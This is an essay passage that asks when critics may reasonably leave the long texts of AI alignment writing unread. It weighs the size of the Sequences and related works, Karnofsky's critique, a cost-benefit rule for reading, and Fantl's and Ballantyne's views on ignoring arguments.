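# When a field can reasonably dismiss arguments too long to read: the case of AI alignment

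## The long texts of AI alignment and why they are long

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than their builders. The central argument of some of its best-known writers, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) ruin argument, is that AI able to do science at human level would, by default, probably kill everyone. Its premises concern the goals such a system would acquire and the power it would have to pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, has probably done more than anyone to spread the argument, mostly through blog posts, chat transcripts and fiction. Critics often hear that they have not read enough of this writing to know what they are rejecting.

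These texts form a canon, a body of writing that a community treats as the full statement of its arguments and expects newcomers to know. This community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

### The texts and their sizes

The oldest part of the canon is the Sequences, blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote at great speed in the late 2000s and later sorted into themes. In 2023 LessWrong's moderators put the site's core readings at over half a million words, in a draft notice for people whose posts they had rejected. David Gerard, a contributor to the sceptics' site RationalWiki and a regular critic of LessWrong, put all the sequences at about a million words and asked whether anyone had counted. By RationalWiki's rough arithmetic, four "core" sequences link to more than 150 posts of 2,000 to 3,000 words each, or 300,000 to 450,000 words in total, and there are eighteen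 sequences in all. For comparison, *The Lord of the Rings* has 473,000 words. The moderators and Gerard were probably counting different selections, and neither figure includes the comments, which add millions of words.

Most of the Sequences are about reasoning, with essays on what counts as evidence, how people fool themselves, what quantum mechanics implies, and what words like "good" refer to. Readers disagree about how much they say about AI. One defender says that Yudkowsky wrote them mainly to convey the thinking behind AI risk, and that every second or third essay in the later half bears directly on alignment. A sceptic who went through the list of titles found no sequence on the subject. Both could be right, and a critic who wants only the argument about AI has no easy way to tell which posts contain it.

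The fiction is longer. Yudkowsky and a co-author who goes by lintamande wrote *Planecrash*, also known as *Project Lawful*, as a series of forum posts. In the story, a young man from a near-utopian version of Earth dies in a plane crash, wakes up in a medieval country ruled by Hell, and begins to lecture on logic. A reader who spent much of 2025 on it gave its length as 1.8 million words, in a comment on a LessWrong review. The reviewer considers it the most explicit account of Yudkowsky's philosophy, but complains that this account is scattered across an R-rated fantasy on an obscure forum. According to another comment on the review, Yudkowsky's earlier novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, is 660,000 words long. It is fan fiction that teaches the Sequences' habits of thought through its plot, and it introduced many people to the community.

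The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit behind much of this work and formerly the Singularity Institute, also arranged a series of online debates in late 2021 between its own researchers and others in the field. MIRI lists twelve chat logs, along with two essays that grew out of the same dispute, and describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". According to a note on the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors fixed only typos and a few confusing sentences. A total word count is hard to find, but the last log alone takes 2 hours and 46 minutes in the audio version by Barnett (2025), *2021 MIRI Conversations*, or about 25,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. The whole set very likely passes 100,000 words.

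Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is short by these standards. It is a list that a patient reader can finish in one sitting. LessWrong's moderators have recommended it, together with a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to newcomers who want to write about AI. It is therefore probably the closest thing to a canonical statement, meaning the version of an argument that its defenders accept as the one a critic must answer. But it is dense. One entry claims in a few sentences that if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would sooner or later be able to build the same thing, so restraint only buys time. A reader who doubts that will want the reasons, many of which are in the longer texts.

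### Reasons for the length

Yudkowsky gave his main explanation before most of these texts existed, in his 2007 post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He defines inferential distance as the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader already accepts and the conclusion being argued. He suggests that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared all their background knowledge. Someone who had found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not what water was for. In such a band, a person who asserted something with no visible support was a liar or a fool. Scientific conclusions can be a hundred steps from common knowledge, but on this account listeners still judge the people who assert them in the same way.

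Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who grew up with a history of science in which simple theories repeatedly turned out to be right. Someone without that background finds the remark only mildly interesting and, seeing the biologist treat it as decisive, decides that the biologist is in love with a pet theory. Explainers tend to go back one step when they need to go back several. Yudkowsky thinks a clear argument has to start from something the audience already believes and lay out every step from there, because an unsupported step makes the speaker look mad. Telling the audience that they lack the background makes things worse, since it sounds condescending.

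The story about hunter-gatherers is speculative and Yudkowsky offers no measurements for it, but the advice does not depend on it. Anyone who has taught a subject with prerequisites has seen the effect. But the distance depends on the reader, so a text that starts far enough back for everybody will be too long for most people. One LessWrong user found the Sequences cumbersome because Yudkowsky assumes a wide gap before each new idea, when a sentence or two would often have been enough for that reader.

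Inferential distance can also be used to deflect criticism. Another reader concluded from the 2007 post that when an expert's argument seems to have a hole, the listener's ignorance is a much more likely cause than a real flaw. This seems fair for evolution, where generations of biologists have checked the steps, but it is much less fair for an argument whose soundness is in dispute. The reader cannot tell whether a step is missing or they have yet to learn it.

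Some of the case is also long because it is cumulative. One example is the claim that a competent agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, that is, as if it gave each outcome a number, weighted the numbers by probability and picked the action with the highest total. No single theorem establishes this. "Dutch book" results show that an agent whose degrees of belief break certain rules will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Other results show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules throws away things it wants. In an essay that the *Planecrash* reviewer quotes, Yudkowsky speaks of "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and says that no rival to expected utility has anything like as many. If the argument's force comes from these results taken together, a summary that keeps only the best theorem makes the argument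 weaker than it is.

How much it has lost depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent, and they are at most partly so. Theorems that start from similar assumptions can fail together. The *Planecrash* comments contain a small example. The reviewer had presented the Shapley value, a formula for dividing the gains from joint work, as the only solution supported by both common sense and mathematics, and said that anyone who departs from it will eventually do something obviously dumb. A commenter replied that the proof assumes that the order in which players join does not matter. Without that assumption, other solutions are available, and an agent does not expose itself to sure losses just by having a different notion of fairness. The reviewer largely conceded, saying that by "dumb" he had meant only that an agent would violate the starting assumptions.

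Texts also grow because their authors answer objections one at a time. A LessWrong moderator said the site's users had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on points such as "we can just unplug it", and did not want to start over with each newcomer. According to one defender of the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote a whole sequence on ethics because unprepared readers go straight to a standard misreading, such as that he is declaring morality objective, or relative. The same defender guessed that half of those who do read the sequence still take it for relativism, and wished that a better writer would write a shorter version. If that guess is roughly right, the extra length did little to help readers understand.

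### Style, habit and the missing editor

A less flattering explanation is that much of the length has little to do with the difficulty of the subject. Sheon Han, a former enthusiast who once found the Sequences thrilling, criticizes the writing in *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay on the blogs that grew up around LessWrong. Han's main example is a Yudkowsky post of about 7,700 words, a dialogue on empirical observation and theoretical reasoning. After finishing it, Han found that the top comment quoted one paragraph as a summary of most of the post and doubted that the rest said enough to justify the length. Han thinks Yudkowsky never outgrew the habit of reasoning aloud, step by step, often against imaginary friends who ask convenient questions. Imitators copied the habit, and Han thinks even the leading bloggers could use an editor.

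The comment is good evidence about that one post, although its writer already knew LessWrong well and may have needed only the paragraph for that reason. Ron Maimon's verdict on the quantum physics posts is harder to discount. Maimon, who answered physics questions online and leaned towards the same "many-worlds" interpretation as Yudkowsky, skimmed most of the series at a LessWrong user's request. He found no glaring errors, but he thought the series was too long for the insight it offered and advised people to read a terser introduction to the same interpretation. If shorter introductions work for the same sort of reader, the subject did not require the longer one.

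The complaint about *Planecrash* is that too little happens for its length. The commenter who measured the Harry Potter novel gave up on it after 200,000 words, which contained about as much action as 25,000 words usually do. The same commenter had just spent sixteen months making a podcast about a different novel of 1.6 million words. The commenter blamed the format, which is fun to write and gives writers no reason to stop. *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, a post about this type of fiction, says the teaching material has a similar problem, because it takes well over a hundred hours to read and most of the lessons are in a small proportion of the words. Defenders answer that a story can give readers a feel for ideas that a lecture would leave abstract, such as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. The reviewer agrees, but points out that novelists build worlds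 in which their own theories work.

No single reason explains why all these texts are long. Inferential distance explains why a series on AI begins with the nature of evidence, but not why a work of fantasy runs to 1.8 million words. The 2021 logs are long because MIRI decided that an unfiltered record was worth more than a readable one, which is defensible for specialists but makes the logs hard going for everyone else.

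### "Read the Sequences"

The length of these texts matters more because critics are pressed to read them. On LessWrong, "read the Sequences" became such a familiar reply to objections that RationalWiki translated it as a two-word obscenity. Gerard defended the sentiment, writing that telling someone to get through a million words of philosophy before they talk to you is "effectively an extremely ...". The underlying dispute is about the burden of engagement, meaning how much of an opponent's case a critic must study before being entitled to reject it.

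Others on the forum used an existing name for this, the Courtier's Reply. The biologist PZ Myers coined the term for the argument of an imaginary courtier, who insists that nobody may call the emperor naked without first studying the scholarly literature on imperial clothing. One user thought the comparison was fair when pointing to a long text hides the lack of an answer, but not when a simple question has a long answer that is easy to get wrong in conversation. This user had once asked a question about personal identity in the site's chat channel and received a link to one of the sequences. The user found it unconvincing, but more useful than an improvised reply would have been.

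According to another, sharper comment in that exchange, the courtier's mistake is to recommend books that could never settle the matter, because they all assume the emperor has clothes and discuss what follows. Nobody has to read them to see that. On this view, length doesn't matter, and a person who recommends a text should be able to say where it supports the disputed claim. This is a reasonable test. "Read the Sequences" fails it when no particular post is named, even if one of the posts does support the claim.

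Critics were also being told to do reading that most of the community had not done. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, 253 respondents, or 23.2 per cent, said they had read almost all of the Sequences.

By 2023 the reply had become something closer to an entry requirement. Traffic had doubled in a year, many of the new arrivals wanted to write about AI, and the moderators said they expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, whether from the posts themselves or in some other way. Their draft notice listed failure to build on the site's standard responses as a common reason for rejection. One moderator tried to welcome newcomers who challenge the basic assumptions while turning away those who repeat a point the forum has answered many times. This distinction is sensible, but the people applying it are the ones who believe they have already answered the point.

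### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The best test of the advice to "read the Sequences" is a critic who had already read them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's organisation. He reported having read the vast majority of the Sequences, including a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI might improve. He had enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he thought they had little relevance to his objections.

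Karnofsky made three main objections. The first was that a superintelligent agent would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had done their best to give it good values, because the fate of the world would depend on a theory they had never tested. The second was that the scenario required a chain of specific developments, each open to doubt. The third, which drew the most attention, was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive. Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not work the same way, computing the best action and displaying it without carrying it out. He had looked for a published answer and found one passage that came close, by Yudkowsky, but he judged it vague.

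He wrote that for a long time he gave his own doubts very little weight because he assumed he had misunderstood something. The Institute's supporters had also attributed such doubts to a layman's confusion. He took his doubts more seriously after reading what the supporters recommended and talking at length with people on both sides. He found the arguments too vague to refute properly. He knew of no statement of the Institute's case more concise than a page on its website, so he wrote the case out himself in six steps.

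Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or, where incorrect, ones that the Institute had not addressed "in clear argumentative writing". He put the tool question in the second group. He thus admitted that, on at least one central point, a critic could not find a usable answer by reading the Institute's work, though this does not show that Karnofsky was right about tools.

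Karnofsky then set terms for further reading. He could not promise to read all the comments, since anyone can write one in minutes. He would read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of reply, provided that the Institute marked them as authorised and cleared them for the public, with the endorsement of its executive director or a majority of its board. After that he might read more, or stop if he found it a waste of time. Fifty thousand words is about a tenth of the moderators' later figure for the core readings. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both posted responses within months, which added a little to the canon. Karnofsky's critique was also long, and in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong user proposed splitting it into separate discussions because its "sheer length" made the debate hard to follow.

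### Three acts of dismissal

People on both sides of these quarrels use "dismiss" to mean declining to read an argument, keeping one's view unchanged, or publicly calling the argument wrong. Karnofsky did all three in one post, on different grounds. He said he would not read every comment, that he was unlikely to take a favourable view of the Institute until he saw clear answers, and that its argument seemed to him "both wrong and poorly argued".

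Someone who declines to read a text has to judge that the hours would do more good elsewhere, but doesn't have to hold any opinion on whether the text is right. Karnofsky could skip a thousand comments while fully expecting some of them to be correct.

A shortage of time does not justify keeping one's view unchanged, because that is a matter of belief. Somebody who never opens the Sequences may still know that intelligent people found them convincing, or that a knowledgeable physicist found part of them sound but padded. Such facts can call for a change of mind, perhaps a small one, without any reading. To keep their view, a person needs some reason to think that what they know about the unread text is not enough to change it. Karnofsky's early deference shows that a person can set an argument aside without holding to their own view. For years he thought the argument was skipping steps, but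 he still gave his own opinion almost no weight.

Publicly calling an argument wrong requires more care than deciding to stop reading it, because many people will assume the critic has read the argument and won't read it themselves. The critic should therefore either know the argument or say plainly where that knowledge stops. The *Planecrash* reviewer does the latter when he doubts that Yudkowsky has worked out how to tell a threat from a legitimate deterrent, and adds that the answer may be in an appendix he has not read. A hostile commenter on LessWrong passed judgment on Yudkowsky's theory of ethics after struggling through one 7,000-word summary essay, and admitted only when challenged that he had not read the sequence behind it. He may have been entitled to stop reading there, but he should have told his readers at the start that he had.

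## What a reading costs and when it is worth paying

Whether to read a long text is a decision about time, and a result in decision theory seems to favour reading. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. If Good's theorem applied to the AI canon, a critic who refused to read it would be irrational.

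### Good's theorem and its conditions

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The gambler gains a dollar if the horse wins and loses a dollar if it doesn't. A gambler who gives Red Rum a 40 per cent chance would lose 20 cents on average by betting, so he stays out. A tipster then offers a free forecast. The gambler thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that Red Rum wins 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of a win and 20 per cent after a forecast of a loss. If the tipster forecasts a win, betting gains 20 cents on average. If the tipster forecasts a loss, the gambler still stays out. Before he hears the forecast, listening is therefore worth 10 cents on average. If the tipster were too unreliable to change the gambler's decision, listening would be worth nothing, but it would not leave him worse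 off.

The general proof is almost as short. Let g(j,k) be the part of the expected utility of act j that comes from cases where the observation has result k. A person who does not look must pick one act for all results and gets maxⱼ Σₖ g(j,k). A person who looks can pick the best act for each result and gets Σₖ maxⱼ g(j,k). Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. The second can't be smaller, because the person who looks could still choose the same act every time.

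Good's theorem holds "provided that the cost is negligible", and the cost of reading a long text never is. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the costs that the theorem leaves out with the example of reading everything on a subject before writing a paper about it.

The theorem also assumes that people know they will handle the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should refuse the experiment even if it is free. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, a 2025 paper on how agents refine their values, lists dynamic consistency among the theorem's conditions, which roughly means that the agent will later stick to the plan that looks best now. A reader who expects a clever book to talk them into something foolish does not meet this condition. Good's guarantee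 also depends on being able to ignore what one learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, without that ability, free information can harm a cautious agent who has only a range of probabilities to go on. Readers who have just found an argument convincing are in a similar position, since they can't easily ignore it.

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, gives a small example in which true information makes a person worse off. The world is in state a, b or c, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in the others, so a person who knows nothing more will not bet. Suppose the person learns only "not c" in state a, only "not a" in state c, and the truth in state b. Each message, taken at face value, makes b more likely than not, so the person always bets and loses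 1/7 on average. The person forgets that "not c" arrives only when the state is a. Readers of a long one-sided text can make the same mistake if they weigh its arguments without asking whether a capable advocate would have produced equally good ones for a false claim.

### A rule for readers who can be wrong

To account for the effort of reading and the risk of being convinced of a false claim, consider a reader who would otherwise ignore the claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, which the reader has to estimate before reading from outward signs such as the author's record. Let s be the chance that the text convinces the reader if the claim is true, and f the chance that it does so if the claim is false. Acting on a true claim gains L, acting on a false one loses C, and reading takes time and effort worth c.

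With probability p·s the claim is true, the text convinces the reader, and the reader gains L. With probability (1−p)·f the claim is false, the text convinces the reader anyway, and the reader loses C. In the remaining cases the reader carries on as before. The cost c is due in every case, so the text is worth reading if

p·s·L − (1−p)·f·C − c > 0.

The first two terms together are the value of information, the expected improvement in the decision before subtracting the cost of reading.

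Gerard puts the Sequences at a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That speed is realistic, since Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. People who read much faster lose much of the meaning.

Let p be 0.02, s 0.6 and f 0.1. Gains and losses are in hours of the reader's own work, with L at 10,000 (about five years) and C at 500 (about three months). The expected gain is then 120 hours, the expected loss from bad persuasion is 49 and the reading time is 67, which leaves a net gain of about 4 hours. If f is 0.2, the expected loss from bad persuasion doubles, and the result is a net loss of about 45 hours. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the AI canon. The table shows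 the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Result in hours, f = 0.1 | Result in hours, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −45 |
| p = 0.01 | −56 | −106 |
| p = 0.03 | +65 | +16 |
| s = 0.5 | −16 | −65 |
| L = 5,000 | −56 | −105 |
| L = 20,000 | +124 | +75 |
| 175 words a minute | −24 | −73 |
| 300 words a minute | +15 | −34 |
| Half a million words | +38 | −11 |

A result of +4 is well within the error of any of these guesses. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether p is 1 or 3 per cent, and that difference alone decides whether the reading is worthwhile. Length matters less than people who argue about it suggest. Cutting the text to the half-million words of LessWrong's core readings saves 33 hours, while lowering f from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth 49 hours.

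The rule applies only when p is below about 0.048. At p = 0.02, acting on the claim without reading the argument would lose 290 hours on average, so ignoring the claim is the right default. Above the threshold, acting without reading is better than ignoring the claim. Reading is then useful because it can prevent acting on a false claim, and its value has to be calculated differently.

By this rule, once f passes about 0.24, this reader loses more from bad persuasion than they gain, so the text would do harm even if it took no time to read. Good's ideal reasoner would avoid this harm because, with f at 0.3, they would see that finding the text convincing had raised the claim's probability only from 2 to about 4 per cent, and would not act on the claim.

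### How easily a false argument convinces

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger from the LessWrong community, describes what it is like to have a high f in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read pseudohistory. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. Some traced Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and others to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, even when someone shows him a brilliant argument against it that he agrees makes sense.

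He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and he is right if false arguments convince him as often as true ones. When s equals f, finding a text convincing is no evidence, and p stays at 0.02. In the worked example, a reader with both at 0.6 who acts on whatever convinces them can expect to lose about 240 hours, while one who reads but doesn't change their mind loses only the 67 hours of reading. Alexander's experience also suggests that readers can roughly measure their own f by reading several incompatible theories in a field and counting how many seem proven.

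He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can find out that something basic is wrong. The policy's drawback is that if everyone followed it, nobody would consider a strange but true claim.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how s and f compare. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the case against was usually the true one. In the first study, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered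 belief by 12.1, and the difference was not significant. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger. But belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of those who heard the case against, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for.

Large shifts in belief are the better comparison here, because small ones rarely change what a person does. The large shifts favour the truth by a little over two to one, while the worked example assumed six to one. If s were 0.16 and f 0.07, the example would give about −69, and the text would not be worth reading even if reading it took no time. These were short chats with undecided members of the public, and a specialist with weeks to think should do better. Checking the facts gives only limited protection, since the chatbot could still raise belief in a conspiracy when most of what it said was accurate. Rebuttals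 did help. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

A reader who searches online for a rebuttal may not find one. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles with or without searching online first. Searching made them more likely to believe the false ones. In one experiment, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which often repeated the same story. Something similar could happen with any unusual thesis that only its supporters have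 written about at length.

Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, concludes that people outside a field should read its arguments to understand them, but give them little weight against the expert view. In terms of the rule, this pushes s and f towards zero, leaving only the cost and the value of the understanding. He also recommends "shallow research", which means reading mainstream sources to find out whom to trust. This advice works well for topics like the Holocaust or vaccines, where readers can defer to an expert consensus. It is less useful for the AGI ruin argument, because informed people disagree about it and its critics are often AI researchers themselves. But Levy also stresses that expertise is narrow, and this applies to those researchers too. Someone who trains language models for a living can check claims about training, but is probably no better than other people at spotting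 a bad argument about evolution or the theory of rational choice.

### Reading in stages, and sending someone else

A reader can start with the first 5,000 of the million words, which take 20 minutes, and then decide whether to continue. Suppose the opening keeps the reader going in 80 per cent of cases if the claim is true and in 40 per cent if it is false. The reader then spends the other 66 hours only about two times in five, so the average reading time is 27 hours. If s and f for the rest of the text stay at 0.6 and 0.1, the expected result rises from +4 to +49. If f is 0.2, it rises from −45 to +29.

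Part of that improvement comes from the hours saved, and part from the reader dropping false texts before being convinced by them. The second part is doubtful, because a writer who can make a false case convincing can probably write a good opening too. If every false text that would have convinced the reader also passes the 20-minute test, the results are about +20 and −29. Sampling is still better than committing to the whole text, but the result for a gullible reader is still negative.

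Which 5,000 words the reader picks also matters. The Sequences begin with essays on reasoning, so their opening gives a fair idea of how Yudkowsky thinks but says little about the case about AI. A critic would often learn more from the passage that defends the step in the argument they doubt most, if somebody can point to it.

The calculation changes again for a field. If all 1,000 of its members read the million words, they spend about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. If three of them read and report back, they spend about 200 hours, or 12 minutes per member of the field. In the bad case, with f at 0.2, a lone reader expected to lose 45 hours. If everyone instead follows the majority of the three, and the three make their mistakes independently, a false text has about a 0.10 chance of winning the vote, a true one has about a 0.65 chance, and each member can expect to gain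 about 78 hours. If the three always make the same mistakes, the vote adds no protection, but each member can still expect to gain about 22 hours because the reading takes so little time per member.

These figures assume that every member has as much at stake as the lone reader. Suppose only ten of them would ever act on the claim. The field still gains about 590 hours if the readers' mistakes are independent, but only about 20 if they are shared. It should therefore choose readers who are unlikely to be misled by the same arguments. Medicine has gone furthest in delegating its reading. Alexander notes that doctors ignore most exciting new studies and rely on institutions to sift the research, which he thinks is sensible when so many of the studies are wrong. Some AI organisations have also appointed readers, and machine summaries may reduce the reading time further if they keep the parts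 that the conclusion depends on.

With these numbers, each of the 1,000 can be right to leave the canon unread, but the field is still wrong if nobody reads it. A critic who says "I don't have time" is explaining only their own decision not to read it, which doesn't justify the whole field in ignoring it.

### When the claimed stakes are enormous

So far L has been five years of one person's work. The AGI ruin argument is about the death of everyone, so a defender could reasonably object that L should be larger. If L stands for billions of lives, p·s·L is far larger than the other terms even when p is one in a million, and the rule seems to require every critic to read the whole canon.

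It would also oblige them to read a great many other things, since anyone can write that the fate of the world depends on their book. The same problem arises with Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. Alexander has heard of a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of it. In a modern version, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, or met anyone who lives by it.

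One problem with the objection is that if L is that large, p·L is also far greater than C, so critics should do what the text recommends immediately, without reading it. They should also do the same for every rival text, which is impossible when the texts give opposite advice.

C cannot stay at 500 hours either. If one book says that AI development must stop to save humanity and another says that only faster development can save it, acting on the wrong one could do as much harm as acting on the right one would do good. If C equals L in the worked example, reading does more harm than good unless f is below about 1.2 per cent. Few people could honestly claim to be that hard to fool. L should also include only the difference that one reader's actions would make. That is a tiny share of the total, but a tiny share of billions of lives may still be a lot.

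The defenders' best reply is that their claim has a better than one-in-a-million chance of being true. Many texts announce the end of the world, but a well-informed outsider would give very few of them even a 1 per cent chance, and the stakes are a good reason to look harder at those few. I think this is right, but it moves the argument from L to p, so the defenders have to show that p is high enough.

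Suppose a hundred million-word texts make the same claim about the fate of humanity. The stakes are the same for each, so they can't help a reader choose among them. Reading them all would take about 6,700 hours, more than three working years, but spending twenty minutes on each would take 33 hours, less than a working week. If five texts pass that first screening, having three people read each of them in full would take about 1,000 hours in total, an average of one hour per member in a field of 1,000.

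## Whether a critic may reject an argument unread

A critic who decides that the canon is not worth the time still has an opinion about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. The time needed to read the canon doesn't settle whether they should keep that opinion, and philosophers disagree about what does. Jeremy Fantl, of the University of Calgary, thinks people may often keep their view and ignore an argument against it, even if they can't say what is wrong with the argument. Nathan Ballantyne thinks that knowing about a large body of unread evidence should usually make people less sure of their view. Neither was writing about AI, and their examples come mostly from religion, politics and science.

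### Fantl's argument

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl argues that people should often leave an argument against their view alone, even if they have plenty of time. His first premise is that they often know the argument is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false. They can know this without having studied the argument, or after studying it and finding no mistake. Fantl also holds that someone who knows this should not engage with the argument open-mindedly, and often should not engage with it closed-mindedly either.

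Fantl holds that open-minded people must do more than hear an opponent out. They must be willing to shift their view significantly if they spend a good while on the argument, find every step compelling and cannot locate a flaw.

The first premise is uncontroversial in easy cases. A schoolchild who cannot find the division by zero in a "proof" that 2 equals 1 still knows that 2 does not equal 1. Fantl thinks the same holds for many controversial matters. As Stoutenburg notes in a review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl claims to know that there are no psychic phenomena and that human activity is the main cause of global warming. To know that an argument is misleading, a person needs to know only that their own view is true and that the argument contradicts it. They can often tell from the title that an argument contradicts their view.

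The second premise comes from the general principle that people should do whatever their knowledge gives them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. Fantl says that, in the same way, someone who knows that an argument is misleading normally has a decisive reason not to let it lower their confidence.

The case for the third premise is more practical. A person who argues with a closed mind can either admit it, which gives the other side little reason to listen, or pretend to be persuadable, which is manipulative. Fantl allows exceptions, such as correcting a simple error or objecting to demeaning speech.

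### The dogmatism paradox

The second premise leads to a puzzle associated with Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. Suppose someone knows that a claim is true. Evidence against a true claim is misleading, so they know that any evidence against this one will be misleading. They should disregard evidence they know to be misleading, so they should disregard all evidence against the claim, including evidence nobody has found yet. Each step seems plausible, but anyone who followed the reasoning would never change their mind about anything they once knew.

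Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A person who knows that a claim is true may also know that any evidence against it would be misleading. Once they have such evidence, they may no longer know that the claim is true, and then they no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Fantl agrees that this sometimes happens. If many historians testified on television that George Washington was not the first president of the United States, a viewer would stop knowing that he was.

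Harman's answer helps only people who have already looked at the opposing case. One reviewer of Fantl's book pointed out that, by Fantl's second premise, the viewer should have changed the channel before the historians began to speak. The reviewer called this "ostrich epistemology", in which people get knowledge and then hide. The paradox is hardest to escape for a critic who has read none of the canon, because that critic is in the same position as the viewer before the programme starts.

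Fantl accepts the uncomfortable conclusion. He compares his rule to "it is safe to shoot if the gun is empty", which is true, but someone who wrongly believes the gun is empty can kill a person by following it. He also admits that the book gives little help to people trying to find out whether they really know something.

### Why an amateur might keep more than an expert

Fantl thinks a person can still know something after finding no apparent flaw in an argument against it, because unsurprising evidence is weak. Two heads in a row do little to show that a coin is biased, because fair coins often land that way. Similarly, clever people can build convincing arguments for false conclusions, and amateurs should expect to fall for some of them. An amateur who finds no flaw has therefore learned very little. An expert who finds none has learned more, because they would usually have caught a flaw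 if there were one.

Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 95 per cent sure of a claim, and each reads an argument against it. If the argument is sound, each has a 95 per cent chance of finding no flaw. If it is misleading, the amateur has an 80 per cent chance of finding no flaw, and the expert 10 per cent. After finding no flaw, the amateur should still be about 94 per cent sure of the claim, but the expert only about 67 per cent. Alexander's refusal to trust his own reactions to pseudohistory rests on the same reasoning. The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion is slightly weaker than Fantl's, because he thinks an amateur may sometimes keep full confidence.

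Fantl applies this to atheists who meet the fine-tuning argument, according to which the constants of physics suit life too well to be an accident. He also applies it to people who deny psychic powers despite statistical reviews of laboratory experiments that seem to support their existence. He says that in both cases the denier's sense that the conclusion is obviously false can amount to knowledge, perhaps because it sums up a lifetime of experience. Deniers can keep that knowledge even if they struggle with the statistics.

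Ballantyne objected to this when the two philosophers debated the book in the journal *Dialogue* in 2024. He agrees that someone who cannot find the flaw in a paper by industry-funded scientists still knows that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks they keep that knowledge because they are aware of the expert consensus and the authors' likely bias. He argues that a sense of obviousness is reliable only in people who have seen enough of the relevant evidence, and an amateur has not. He also imagines an amateur thinking that an expert in the same position would have to become somewhat less confident. The amateur avoids this only because they have never done the work, which seems a poor reason to stay confident.

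Fantl replied that the amateur could just as well reason that the argument would look worrying to anyone who didn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He conceded that this reasoning may fail once the amateur learns that an expert has tried and failed to find one. His concession matters for AI alignment because some experts accept much of the argument.

The two also disagreed about what an open mind is. Ballantyne suggested that it might just be a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl replied that a scholar can study Zeno's arguments against motion for a lifetime without being at all willing to conclude that nothing moves. If an open mind requires a willingness to be persuaded, a critic could read the whole canon with a closed mind.

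Fantl advises academic authors to present the opposing case fully, because this trains readers to judge the author's own argument and makes that argument harder to dismiss. Much of the Sequences offers similar training. By Fantl's reasoning, a critic who works through them and still finds no flaw in the case about AI would, oddly, have less excuse for ignoring it than one who never started.

### What unread evidence does to a belief

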